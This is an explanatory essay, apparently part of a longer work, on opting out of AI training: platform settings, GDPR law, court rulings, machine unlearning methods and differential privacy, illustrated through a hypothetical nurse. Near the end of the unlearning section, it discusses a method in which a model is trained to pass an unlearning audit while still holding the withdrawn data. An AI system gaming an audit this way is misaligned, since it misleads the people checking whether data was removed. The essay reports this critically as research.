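Refusing is often harder on social platforms, which hold both posts and chats. Surfshark's *AI training on social media* (2026) examined ten of the largest platforms and found that eight trained on users' data by default. Surfshark, which sells privacy software and so has an interest in the subject, counted every click or entry needed to refuse. Refusing took three to five actions on Snapchat, LinkedIn, X and Pinterest, eight on Facebook and Instagram for public posts, and 19 on TikTok. Discord said it did not train on user data, and the researchers couldn't establish what Kwai did.

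Reddit offered no opt-out. It licenses its discussions to Google and OpenAI. A nurse who has spent years answering questions in a health forum there can therefore refuse future use only if she stops posting. On X she could make her account private, which keeps her posts out of Grok's training but also hides them from most readers.

Meta's rules depend on where a person lives. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that only people in Brazil and Europe could opt out. Surfshark found that by 2026 people anywhere could submit an objection form, but that Meta didn't have to grant the request where no law required it. PolitiFact quoted David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, as saying that people in the United States have no standardised legal right to opt out of AI training. PolitiFact was checking a viral post that told users to object through a Meta form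 that was actually for reporting answers containing somebody's personal information.

### Old chats and deleted chats

Opting out of training usually does not apply retroactively. OpenAI and xAI promise not to train on new conversations, and the older Copilot app's switch also covers only future activity. *LinkedIn can start using your posts for AI training from this week* quotes LinkedIn's terms as saying that opting out "does not affect training that has already taken place". Removing data from a trained model is a separate technical problem.

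Chats that a company has stored but not yet used fall between the two, and deleting them can help. Anthropic says it won't use deleted conversations for future training, and Axios reported a similar promise from Meta about deleted posts and chats. Google, however, can keep chats for up to three years after the user deletes her activity if human reviewers have already seen them, because it has disconnected those chats from her account. The nurse would do best to change the setting first and then delete old chats, ideally before anyone reviews them or a training run begins.

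A court can also stop a company from deleting data. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The *New York Times* and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that the logs might contain evidence. The order covered temporary chats and chats that users had deleted, but exempted Enterprise and Edu customers. OpenAI objected, but the district judge upheld the order in June.

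From 26 September 2025, the order no longer required OpenAI to preserve new chats, but the company had to keep some of those it had already saved. It said it stored these separately and that only a small legal and security team could access them. The order required the chats to be preserved as evidence and did not give OpenAI permission to train on them. Deleting a chat could therefore still have kept it out of a model's training data, even though OpenAI retained a copy.

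### Consent and objection in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal ground for using personal data, and the United Kingdom has its own version of the law. Two of the six grounds matter most for training, and they give the nurse different ways to refuse.

The first is consent. The company has to ask, and the person's agreement must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Silence or a pre-ticked box doesn't count. Article 7(3) lets her withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. But withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful. If the nurse validly agrees in March and withdraws in September, the company can still rely on her consent for a training run in June.

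The second ground is legitimate interest, which doesn't require the person's consent. The company must have a lawful purpose and need the data to achieve it, and the person's interests and rights must not outweigh that purpose. Article 21 lets her object on grounds relating to her particular situation, and the company must then stop using her data unless it can show compelling grounds that override hers. She can object unconditionally only to direct marketing.

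Google relies on legitimate interest to improve its models with Gemini chats. It asks for consent to train on audio and recordings from Gemini Live, the spoken version, and leaves this training off by default. If the nurse types a question with the "Keep activity" setting on, Google may train on it. If she asks aloud, Google may train on the transcript but needs her permission to use the recording.

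A training switch that is on by default can't produce valid consent under the GDPR. It can still be lawful as a convenient way to object, if the company has a legitimate interest. Letting people opt out without giving a reason goes further than Article 21 requires. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, listed such unconditional opt-outs among the measures that can help a developer justify training.

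LinkedIn began training AI on European members' data on 3 November 2025. Open Terms Archive's *LinkedIn shares data with Microsoft and its subsidiaries to train AI models* shows that LinkedIn's terms relied on legitimate interest. Island.is, the Icelandic government's website, warned users that the setting was already on and that they had to change it before that date. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, the Dutch regulator had extreme concerns about this default. The *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* explains that the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises LinkedIn in the EU, accepted an opt-out as a way to object but required the company to report on its safeguards within five months.

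### Meta and the Cologne ruling

The sharpest legal dispute over this approach involved Meta. In 2024 the company began telling Europeans that it would train its AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts. In *Bringing Generative AI Experiences to People in Europe*, Meta argued that the models had to learn from information reflecting Europe's "diverse cultures and languages". It paused the plan that June at the Irish regulator's request. In April 2025 it announced that it would go ahead, with training planned to start on 27 May, and offered a form for objections.

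The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on users' posts. The association argued that Meta had not shown it needed the data, and that some posts revealed sensitive matters such as health or religion, which the GDPR protects more strictly. It also relied on the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data from different services.

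On 23 May 2025 the court refused an injunction. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in developing its AI and could not reasonably achieve the same result by less intrusive means. The data came from posts users had already made public, and Meta had taken steps to remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. Users could also object or make their posts private. The court didn't think putting posts from two services into one training set counted as combining data under the Digital Markets Act, because Meta was not linking the records of particular people.

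The ruling came in urgent proceedings after only a summary examination, so it didn't settle the matter for every court in Europe. Because it gave considerable weight to people's ability to refuse, it matters whether users saw and understood Meta's notices. Someone who hadn't opened Facebook for years might have many public posts without knowing she needed to object.

Meta may still process information about people who object or who don't use its products, according to a copy of its objection form posted online. If a colleague posted publicly about the nurse's work on a ward, for example, the nurse's objection would cover her own public posts and her chats with Meta's AI, but not necessarily the colleague's post.

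In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would make it easier for developers to train AI on personal data without asking, by stating explicitly that they may rely on legitimate interest unless the person's interests outweigh theirs or another law requires consent. It would also make refusing easier by giving people an unconditional right to object to this use of their data. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both approve the change before it becomes law.

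### Whether leaving a switch on is consent

A practice can be lawful under legitimate interest without anyone having agreed to it, so people who leave training on may not have consented in the ordinary sense. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, compares data collection with medical and social research, where participants learn about a study's aims, procedures and risks and can usually revoke their consent at any time. The chatbots' settings meet some conditions like these better than others.

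Users can learn from the policies that a company may train on their chats, but rarely which chats it chooses or what a model learns from them. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of an index of how much AI developers disclose, scored xAI 0 for disclosing the usage data in its training. Users can't easily judge how their chats affect a model's values if they don't know whether the developer used them.

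Kane points out that most people don't read the terms and conditions before using a new service. Even a careful reader could miss that the "Keep activity" setting controls training as well as her chat history, or that giving a thumbs-down overrides her opt-out. The viral post about Meta's form shows that people who try to refuse can misunderstand what they are submitting.

**Freedom from pressure.** Nobody forces the nurse to leave ChatGPT's training switch on. But people who are busy or haven't noticed the switch will often leave it on, and TikTok's 19 steps would discourage many people who do notice the setting. How a company asks also matters. When Anthropic introduced its training choice in August 2025, existing users saw a pop-up with a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller training switch already set to on. Asking people directly is better than burying the choice in settings, but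 someone who clicked through quickly would have agreed to training, perhaps without meaning to.

ChatGPT users lose fairly little by refusing training. They keep their chat history, although before 2024 they had to give up saved history to refuse. Gemini users lose more. With Keep Activity off, they lose access to some connected apps, including Google Workspace, and to tasks that need Gemini's remote browser. Some of these features may need stored activity to work, but storing a chat to help the user and training a model on it are separate uses. OpenAI and the older Copilot app let people allow storage without training.

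The losses that are hardest to avoid come from leaving a service. A job-seeker may feel unable to leave LinkedIn, and the nurse can't take her health forum's members with her if she quits Reddit. Kane regards the usual advice, to turn off some settings or stop using a service, as a false choice, because abstaining can mean losing contact with one's community. This objection applies more to Reddit than to ChatGPT, where a user who has found the opt-out setting loses little by refusing.

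Leaving the switch on is therefore weak evidence of consent, as it was for the shopkeepers on Shoptet.

### Why developers train by default

Developers argue that learning from real use benefits everyone. OpenAI says that users' content makes its models more accurate, more capable and safer. Google says chats help it develop features and detect abuse. X lists keeping Grok "politically unbiased" among its reasons for training on posts and chats, so by its own account, a person who refuses is withholding data it uses to shape the model's politics.

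These benefits are plausible. A reported error can help prevent the same mistake for millions of other people. The EFF, an American digital rights group, accepts in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that AI tools generally become more useful with more data, but it still thinks people should always be able to opt out.

Training on chats by default might also give developers a more representative picture of what users need, because it includes people who never open the settings. If developers trained only on chats from people who had switched training on, they would hear mostly from enthusiasts. But the default provides this broader picture only by including people who haven't decided. Asking everyone directly, with neither answer preselected, would avoid relying on enthusiasts to find a switch, though those who agreed might still differ from those who refused.

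OpenAI provides business accounts to companies, universities and hospitals without training on their content by default, which weakens the claim that a good service depends on default-on training. OpenAI could reply that it can do this only because consumers supply the data instead. That may be true, but it means individuals bear a burden from which organisations with more bargaining power are exempt.

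To measure how much it would lose by asking permission first, a developer could repeat Fan and colleagues' web-page comparison with chats. OpenAI cites no such result in its explanation of why it trains on chats.

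## Removing a person's data from a trained model

If a company trained a model on the nurse's chats before she refused, deleting the chats does not change the model. Training has already adjusted its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. To undo this, the company would have to change or replace the model.

### Whether the right to erasure reaches a model

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have a company erase their personal data. The right applies, for example, when the company no longer needs the data, when it processed the data unlawfully, or when the person has withdrawn consent or successfully objected to the processing. It has exceptions, such as when the company has a legal duty to keep the records.

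The right to have personal data deleted clearly covers the chats on the company's servers. It may also cover models trained on those chats, as researchers often assume, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) calls that reading "still very much up for debate".

The debate is about whether a model contains personal data at all. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model does not, because it stores statistical relations between word fragments rather than the texts themselves. On that view, the nurse could demand that the company erase her chats or address an answer that reveals her details, but her data rights would not cover the model's parameters.

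The European Data Protection Board took a different view that December in Opinion 28/2024. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. The GDPR doesn't apply to an anonymous model, so Article 17 can't require the company to change it.

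Under the Board's test, which is close to the trace test, a model that could reproduce the nurse's account of a family illness would contain her personal data, and she could invoke Article 17 to request erasure.

The company would then have to find everything she wanted removed. Her chats are fairly easy to find because they belong to an account. Text and images from the web are harder, because training datasets seldom record whom each item concerns. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a person wants her photographs removed, and the developer has to decide whether that includes family photographs and pictures in which she is only in the background. The company would have to decide the same about reprints of the nurse's blog, quotations from it and colleagues' posts about her.

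### Matching a model that never had the data

The most direct remedy is to take the person's data out of the training set and train a new model from scratch. Researchers use this retrained model as the standard for judging every other method.

Let D be the full training data, F the part to remove and A the training procedure, whose result varies by chance. An unlearning procedure U starts from the trained model and produces a new one. It is exact if

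U(A(D), F) and A(D without F) have the same probability distribution.

This means that for any set of possible models, the chance of ending up with one of them is the same whether the developer unlearns F or never trained on it. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that matching answers on a finite list of prompts would not be enough.

Even after exact unlearning, a model may still produce what the person wanted removed. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because its training data included people's holiday photographs from Disney parks. Similarly, a model retrained without the nurse's chats might guess her health problems from a few details in a prompt and what it learned about similar people.

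Bogen and colleagues therefore separate removal, which takes away the effect of particular training data, from suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely. If the nurse objects that the company used her chats without permission, suppression doesn't address her complaint. If she fears the chatbot will reveal her illness, a filter on its answers may help her more than retraining would, though the company may have to keep her details to recognise and block them.

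### Retraining only part of a system

Retraining a model like GPT-6 Astra for every request would be extremely expensive. In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed an exact method that requires less retraining, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer divides the data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' outputs, for example by a vote. When someone withdraws their data, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. To reduce the retraining further, the developer can train each model on one slice of its shard at a time, save a copy after each slice, and restart from the last copy saved before the person's data was used.

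With 20 shards, a single request means retraining one model, or 5% of the system. The saving shrinks as more people ask. If k people make requests and each person's data sits in one randomly chosen shard, the average number of shards to retrain is

20 × (1 − 0.95^k).

| Requests handled together | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
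| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

Handling requests in batches saves some work. If the developer handled 20 requests one at a time, it would retrain a shard 20 times, which is about as much work as retraining the whole system.

The calculation also assumes the developer knew which data belonged to whom. If it spread 60 of the nurse's blog posts at random across the 20 shards, her request alone would affect about 19 shards.

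SISA works better for systems that sort things into categories than for chatbots. Twenty language models each trained on a twentieth of the text would be weaker than one trained on all of it, and the company would have to run all 20 to produce a combined answer. Developers also can't add sharding after a model is trained. Bogen and colleagues cite Llama 3 405B, a large open model from Meta, as one that nobody can now make compatible with such methods. Some newer designs confine the removable data to small components attached to a shared model. Retraining then takes less computation, but this method can't remove data used to train the shared model.

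### Replaying the training run

Another exact method keeps a single model and a detailed log of its training. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) recorded which examples went into each small batch, the random seed, the learning rate and when the parameters changed. To remove examples, the system goes back to a copy of the model saved before it trained on any of them. It then repeats every later step with the same settings, giving the removed examples a weight of zero.

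In the largest test, the model had about 2.8 billion parameters and the request covered a random 5% of the records. The replayed model matched a separate run of the same procedure bit for bit. The log was only 0.037% of the size of one saved copy of the model. But the replay saved little time, taking 3,136 seconds compared with 3,183 for the original run, because one of the removed records had appeared almost at the start.

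If the records to remove fall at m random places in the training run, the developer has to replay about m/(m + 1) of the run on average, even with a copy of the model saved just before the first of those records. Removing one record means replaying about half the run, and removing 20 means replaying about 95%. Replay would take much less compute if all the records came late, so a developer could in principle put data that people are likely to withdraw at the end of training.

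The experiments used a single graphics processor to repeat short additional training runs on existing models. They don't show that the method would work for full pretraining across thousands of processors. The method also needs a log kept during training, so it can't be used on models trained without one.

The phrase "trained without her data" is also ambiguous. On a smaller model, X compared this replay with two other ways of leaving out the same records, one of which repacked the batches to fill the gaps. All three used the same remaining data but produced different parameters, so a developer who promises exact removal has to specify which run it intends to match.

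In another of X's experiments, exact removal of 400 of 4,000 training examples about invented authors barely changed the model's answers. The distribution of scores on questions about the removed material was almost identical to the original model's. The training had been very light, so the model may have learned little from those examples. A developer could therefore do everything the nurse asked, and the chatbot could still seem exactly the same to her.

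### Adjusting the finished model

Because exact methods require so much computation, most unlearning research on language models concerns approximate unlearning, in which the developer trains the finished model a little more. The simplest version is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers a loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Gradient ascent raises this loss on the text to be forgotten, which lowers p.

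Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the text to be forgotten. That loss has no upper limit, so the method keeps changing the model's parameters long after the text has become unlikely, which damages everything else that depends on them. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, report an extreme case in which gradient ascent alone, applied to a set of BBC News articles, reduced the model's score to zero on both the articles to be forgotten and those to be kept. Researchers usually add a second term to the loss that penalises the model for getting worse on a sample of the data to be kept.

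Negative preference optimisation is gentler. It borrows from preference training but uses only a rejected answer, with no preferred one. As Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, set out, its loss for one answer is

−(2/β) × log sigmoid(−β × log(p/p₀)),

where p is the answer's current probability, p₀ is its probability before unlearning, and β controls how quickly the pressure fades. Differentiating this shows that the push against the answer is 2p^β/(p^β + p₀^β) times as strong as under gradient ascent. At the start p equals p₀ and the two methods push equally hard. With β at 1, the push falls to 18% once the answer is ten times less likely than before, and to 0.2% once it is a thousand times less likely.

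Neither method comes with a proof that the result resembles a retrained model, so researchers have to test for that.

### What the checks have found

An obvious first check is to ask the model about the removed material. Researchers often use TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, so that they know exactly what the model has to forget. They train a model on the full set, try to remove some of it, and compare the result with a model trained only on the rest. Several methods do well on direct questions, but the results are much less reassuring after small changes to the model.

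One such change is quantisation, which companies use to make models cheaper to run. It rounds each parameter to one of a few levels. If the levels are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a parameter from 0.32 to 0.28, rounding turns both into 0.3 and erases the change. Wang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation, pairing each in turn with two safeguards for the data to be kept. Across these four combinations, rounding to 4 bits raised the average score for reproducing the news articles meant to be forgotten word for word from 7.8 to 31.5. The score for knowledge of their contents rose less, from 34.7 to 51.5. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unlearning leaving the model in a narrow valley of the loss, where a small shift in the parameters is enough to bring the old behaviour back.

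How much quantisation restores depends on what the model is supposed to forget. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people and taught a model their birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers. Quantisation brought back little of this information after unlearning. But after one version of gradient ascent, the model usually wrote nonsense when asked for the postcodes directly, while an auditor with full access to the model could still recover up to 97% of them.

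Further training can also restore knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) discusses an experiment in which unlearning cut a model's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology from 64.4% to 29.9%. A little training on five examples from outside the removed material brought it back to 62.4%.

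Feng and colleagues doubt that such results always show a failure to forget, because the test itself may teach the model. They took a model released before TOFU existed and trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors. It got better at questions about the others, whom it could not have known about, so the questions must have contained patterns that gave away answers. In another test, a specially optimised prompt raised a model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%, even though that model had never undergone unlearning. A model can also seem to recover much more of its knowledge in a multiple-choice test than when it has to write out an answer. A published score can therefore make unlearning look better or worse than it is.

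Looking inside the model avoids some of these problems. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether a text belonged to the set it was supposed to forget. They estimated how much of this information survived unlearning. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 0.41 bits out of a possible 1 remained after gradient ascent and 0.08 after the best method they tried, compared with 0.002 in a model retrained without the data. Attackers also tended to recover more from models that retained more of this information. These estimates are lower bounds, so a high figure is good evidence that unlearning failed, but a low one is weaker evidence that it worked.

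In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers had added the material shortly before trying to remove it. The nurse's blog would have gone into pretraining, among trillions of other tokens. It may have left less of a trace in the model, but that trace would be harder to separate from what the model learned from similar text. The experiments give little evidence about which effect is larger.

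A chatbot can also get the nurse's data from outside its parameters. Xu and colleagues list search indexes, caches and the memories that assistants store about their users. If the company removed her data from the model but left a summary of her illness in one of these, the chatbot could still use it in an answer.

### Attempts at a removal that lasts

Wang and colleagues' own method imitates rounding during unlearning and changes only the layers that matter most for the forgotten text. After 4-bit quantisation, it lowered the average word-for-word score across their four combinations from 31.5 to 22.0, and the knowledge score from 51.5 to 31.2. But the score on articles the model was supposed to keep also fell, from 47.6 to 35.1.

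Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, found a harsher trade-off in models that developers adapt by training a small set of added parameters. After gradient ascent, accuracy on the forgotten TOFU questions was 0.028, but rounding the added parameters to 4 bits raised it back to 0.262. Their fix kept it at 0.044 but also cut accuracy on the questions to be kept from about 0.52 to 0.045, so the model had in effect lost both sets. A company could hardly impose that loss on its other users to honor one person's withdrawal.

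Another response is to give the person evidence that the company did what she asked. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, call this auditability. The company compares how likely an answer is under the old model and the new one, averaging log p(old) − log p(new) over the answer's tokens. The gap should be large for the withdrawn data and close to zero for the rest. They also tested forgetting, retained ability, and whether outsiders could tell which data the company had removed. None of 11 existing methods passed all four tests, and ten failed on retained ability.

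Their remedy has two parts. The first trains the model directly to increase the audit gap, until the withdrawn answers are on average about 400 times less likely per token than before. The second has the original model draft every answer and rejects drafts that resemble withdrawn material. This improves the scores without removing the data. Passing the audit is much less informative because the company has trained for it, and the model that drafts the answers still contains the nurse's data.

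Records of the procedure are probably better evidence. Abdullah X, following an argument by Thudi and colleagues, notes that a model's parameters can't prove that its developer never used a particular text, since other data might have produced the same parameters. A log can record which data the developer left out of a run, which saved copy the run started from and what model it produced. The nurse would still need someone independent to check that the log was genuine and that the resulting model was the one answering her questions.

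### Removing somebody's ratings

Ratings are harder to remove than text. The record itself is tiny, and the company can delete it in a moment. Undoing its effect on the chatbot means going back through RLHF:

1. The developer deletes the person's comparisons and refits the reward model to the rest.
2. It retunes the chatbot with the new reward model, starting from the version it had before the original tuning.
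3. If the old chatbot wrote training text for later models, it replaces that text and retrains those models too.

In the earlier painkiller question, the nurse and 29 others preferred one answer, while 70 raters preferred a referral to a pharmacist. Removing her choice raises the referral's lead from 0.847 to ln(70/29), or 0.881. If β, the strength of the penalty in tuning, is 0.1, the odds against her answer in the idealised model rise from nearly 4,800 to 1 to about 6,700 to 1. Even though the removal works as intended, it moves the chatbot slightly further from what she wanted.

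The shortcuts for removing text don't transfer easily to preference comparisons. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* that a developer can't unlearn a comparison directly from the chatbot, because a comparison consists of two answers and a choice between them, whereas the chatbot produces a single answer. They therefore first unlearn the comparisons from the reward model, then adjust the chatbot to fit it while keeping its satisfactory answers close to what they were.

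Liu and colleagues designed this method to repair bad answers by finding the misleading comparisons behind them. If a developer used it to withdraw someone's data, it could easily go too far, because the first stage makes the recorded choice less likely under the reward model and, as with gradient ascent, has no natural stopping point. If the nurse had voted the other way, the lead for the referral would have been ln(71/29), or 0.895. That is only 0.014 above 0.881, the lead without her vote, so a developer who overshot by that much would in effect have counted her vote against her own preference.

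Removing a person's data may also have side effects for other people. *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers made a model unlearn groups of undesirable examples, expecting its answers to fit people's preferences better. Unlearning some groups improved the fit, but unlearning others made it worse, particularly when only a small part of the text was bad.

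Ratings also affect later ratings. If the nurse's thumbs-down changed the chatbot in March, people who used it in April saw different answers and rated those. Removing her data exactly would require reproducing what would have happened if she had never taken part, including the answers later users would have seen.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2026), in *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that exact removal is possible in a much simpler setting than a language model. Their system learns from a sequence of T users in an environment small enough to list every situation and action in a table. It adds random noise to its running totals, so that replacing any one user changes the probabilities of the results by only a limited amount, ρ. This technique comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the results, before anyone asks to be removed.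 To remove a user, the system replaces that user with a neutral placeholder, which takes an expected fraction ρ√(ln T) of the work of full retraining. With a million users and ρ at 0.05, that is about 19%. A smaller ρ reduces the work but requires more noise, so the system learns less well. Nobody has shown that this method works for a language model, where no such table is possible.

### Why an influence on values is different from a fact

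An auditor can check whether a model still contains the nurse's postcode, but if she withdraws her rating, there is no similar item to look for. Her choice shifted the chatbot towards one answer over another, and through the reward model it may have slightly affected answers to questions she never saw. Because 29 other people made the same choice, the chatbot would still sometimes give the answer she preferred even if her rating's influence were perfectly removed.

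Suppression makes little sense here either. A filter can block a postcode, but blocking the plain figure for a painkiller dose would remove a view that other raters hold, and she asked only that the company stop counting her rating. The trace test is therefore of little use for a single rating, which leaves the absence test.

It can also be unclear what preference the record contained. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some ratings reflect stable preferences, some reflect weak ones that depend on how the question is asked, and some reflect no preference at all. If the nurse gave a thumbs-up only because an answer was short, the company can remove the effect of that click but not her view of painkillers, because the click never recorded it.

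The law protects her least in this case. Her ratings are personal data as long as the company stores them with her account. But under the Board's test, the GDPR covers a model only if someone could obtain personal data from it, and a shift of 0.03 in a reward model is very unlikely to reveal anything about her. She could probably have her ratings erased but would have no right to have their influence on the model removed.

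### What regulators and developers do

Regulators, unlike individual users, can order a company to delete an entire model, a remedy that American lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures. A 2022 settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. These systems were small and specialised compared with a general chatbot.

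The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 lists deleting a model among the measures regulators may order after unlawful training, if deletion is proportionate and lesser measures are not possible. American copyright law lets courts order the destruction of infringing material. Bogen and colleagues think that deleting a whole model over one person's erasure request would probably be excessive, since it would also discard what the developer had learned from everyone else's data. Such an order would be more plausible if a company had gathered much of its training data unlawfully. Enforcement against chatbot developers has had mixed results so far. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but Xu and colleagues report that a court set aside the decision after OpenAI challenged it.

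No large developer is publicly known to remove a person's ratings from a reward model and retune its chatbot on request, or to do the equivalent for a person's chats or web pages. Companies offer individuals something closer to suppression, such as Meta's form for reporting answers that contain someone's personal information. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything else about the person too.

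In practice, a person's data is more likely to disappear when a company replaces its model with one trained from scratch without that data. The person doesn't control when that happens, and the new model may still learn from text that the old model wrote.

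## Measuring what one person's absence changes

Suppose the company eventually trains a new model without anything the nurse wrote, typed or rated. The remaining test is the absence test, which measures how the model differs from one trained with her data. Outsiders can't run it on a large chatbot, but a much simpler case gives a sense of how much difference her absence might make.

A developer asks 1,000 volunteers whether they prefer blunt or gentle answers, and 700 say blunt. If the nurse, who stayed away, had taken part and chosen gentle, the share for blunt would have been 700 out of 1,001, which is 0.07 percentage points lower. If she had chosen blunt, it would have been 0.03 points higher. Even with volunteers drawn at random, chance alone would typically put the result about 1.4 points away from the true figure for the population, roughly 20 times the largest change her answer could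 have made.

The effect also depends on how the developer combines the answers. Suppose 1,001 people rate their liking for bluntness from 1 to 10. If one of them drops out, the average moves by less than 0.01. The median usually doesn't move, but if 500 people chose 1 and 501 chose 10, losing one of the 501 takes it from 10 to 5.5. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (Qi, Wang and Wang, 2026) derives the general form of this contrast. A few ratings can have large effects in real data too. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that dropping 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, changed which model ranked first.

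The developer can still estimate the nurse's view if she stays away. With nothing else to go on, it can put the chance that she prefers blunt answers at 70%. If 60 of the volunteers are nurses and 48 of them chose blunt answers, a better guess is 80%. Her own answer would have moved that figure to 80.3% or 78.7%, which hardly matters for a default that every user gets. Her answer would matter more for a chatbot that adapts to her, because a guess based on other nurses has a one in five chance of being wrong.

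### What willing people reveal about everyone else

Barocas and Nissenbaum call this problem the "tyranny of the minority" in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (2014), an opinion article in Communications of the ACM. Their example is the American retailer Target, which knew that a few of its customers were pregnant because they had signed up for a baby shower registry. Analysts worked out what was distinctive about those women's purchases, then searched for the same pattern in other customers' records. Target could then identify a woman as probably pregnant even if she had never joined the registry.

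Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that withholding consent protects a person less as the people who do consent become a more representative sample. The nurse's refusal would therefore conceal least if many people like her had taken part. Target also needed to observe each customer's shopping, but the developer of a shared chatbot can set a default that suits most nurses without knowing which of its users are nurses.

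In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) turn the same idea into an economic model. A platform buys people's data to estimate a characteristic of each person. The "leaked information" about a person is how much the data, whoever supplied it, reduces the average squared error of that estimate. If two people's characteristics have correlation ρ, complete data about one removes a share ρ² of the uncertainty about the other.

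Suppose the correlation between the nurse and a colleague is 0.9, and complete information about either of them is worth 1 to the platform. The colleague values her privacy at 0.5 and the nurse values hers at 2. Once the colleague sells her data, the platform has 81% of what it wants to know about the nurse. The nurse has only 19% left to protect, so she would accept 0.38 for her data. Her sale likewise leaves the colleague with only 19% to protect, which lowers the colleague's price from 0.5 to about 0.1. The platform gets both women's data for less than 0.5 in total. The women lose privacy worth 2.5 to them and the platform gains information worth 2, so the trade leaves the three worse off overall. As the correlation approaches 1, both prices fall almost to zero.

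Prices are low in this model because each person has little privacy left to protect once others have shared, so low prices aren't evidence that people care little about privacy. This is another reason to be careful about assuming that people who leave a training switch untouched are indifferent.

The model counts being known as a loss, which fits some refusals better than others. If the nurse wants a chatbot that suits nurses but doesn't want to share her own chats, she benefits from her colleagues' data. Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a mediator remove whatever a person's data reveals about other people before the platform receives it. That would be hard to combine with preference training, because developers build reward models to predict from some people's ratings what others would prefer.

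### Limiting one person's effect in advance

A developer can also use differential privacy to limit how much difference anyone's data makes. The user-level version covers everything that one person contributed. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, define it as follows. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's contributions, and let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness. M is (ε, δ) user-level differentially private if, for every set O of possible results,

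P(M(D) is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in O) + δ.

δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If δ is zero, one person's data can multiply or divide the probability of any result by at most e^ε. Suppose that training without the nurse's data has a 10% chance of producing a chatbot that is blunt by default.

| ε | e^ε | Possible range for that chance with her data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 9.0% to 11.1% |
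| 1 | 2.72 | 3.7% to 27.2% |
| 10 | 22,026 | almost 0% to almost 100% |

These are limits, and her actual effect could be far smaller.

With a small ε, the developer knows before anyone leaves that the absence test will find very little. This protects a nurse who wants privacy, but it also limits her influence, because if her leaving can barely change the chatbot, her joining can't change it much either. A nurse who rates hundreds of answers in the hope of improving the chatbot for her profession has no more individual effect than one who refuses in protest. A developer therefore can't promise people strong privacy of this kind and also tell each of them that her feedback makes a noticeable difference.

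For k people acting together, the limit rises to e^(kε). At ε = 0.1, ten nurses could change a probability by a factor of up to 2.72, and a hundred by a factor of up to 22,026, which is too high to be a practical limit. So a mass withdrawal could matter, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that it would, and the effect would depend on who left.

Differential privacy limits what a model learns from any one person's data, but it doesn't prevent the kind of inference that worried Barocas and Nissenbaum. If most of the nurses who rate answers prefer blunt ones, a differentially private training procedure can still detect that preference and apply it to a nurse who never rated anything.

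### Adding noise to the ratings themselves

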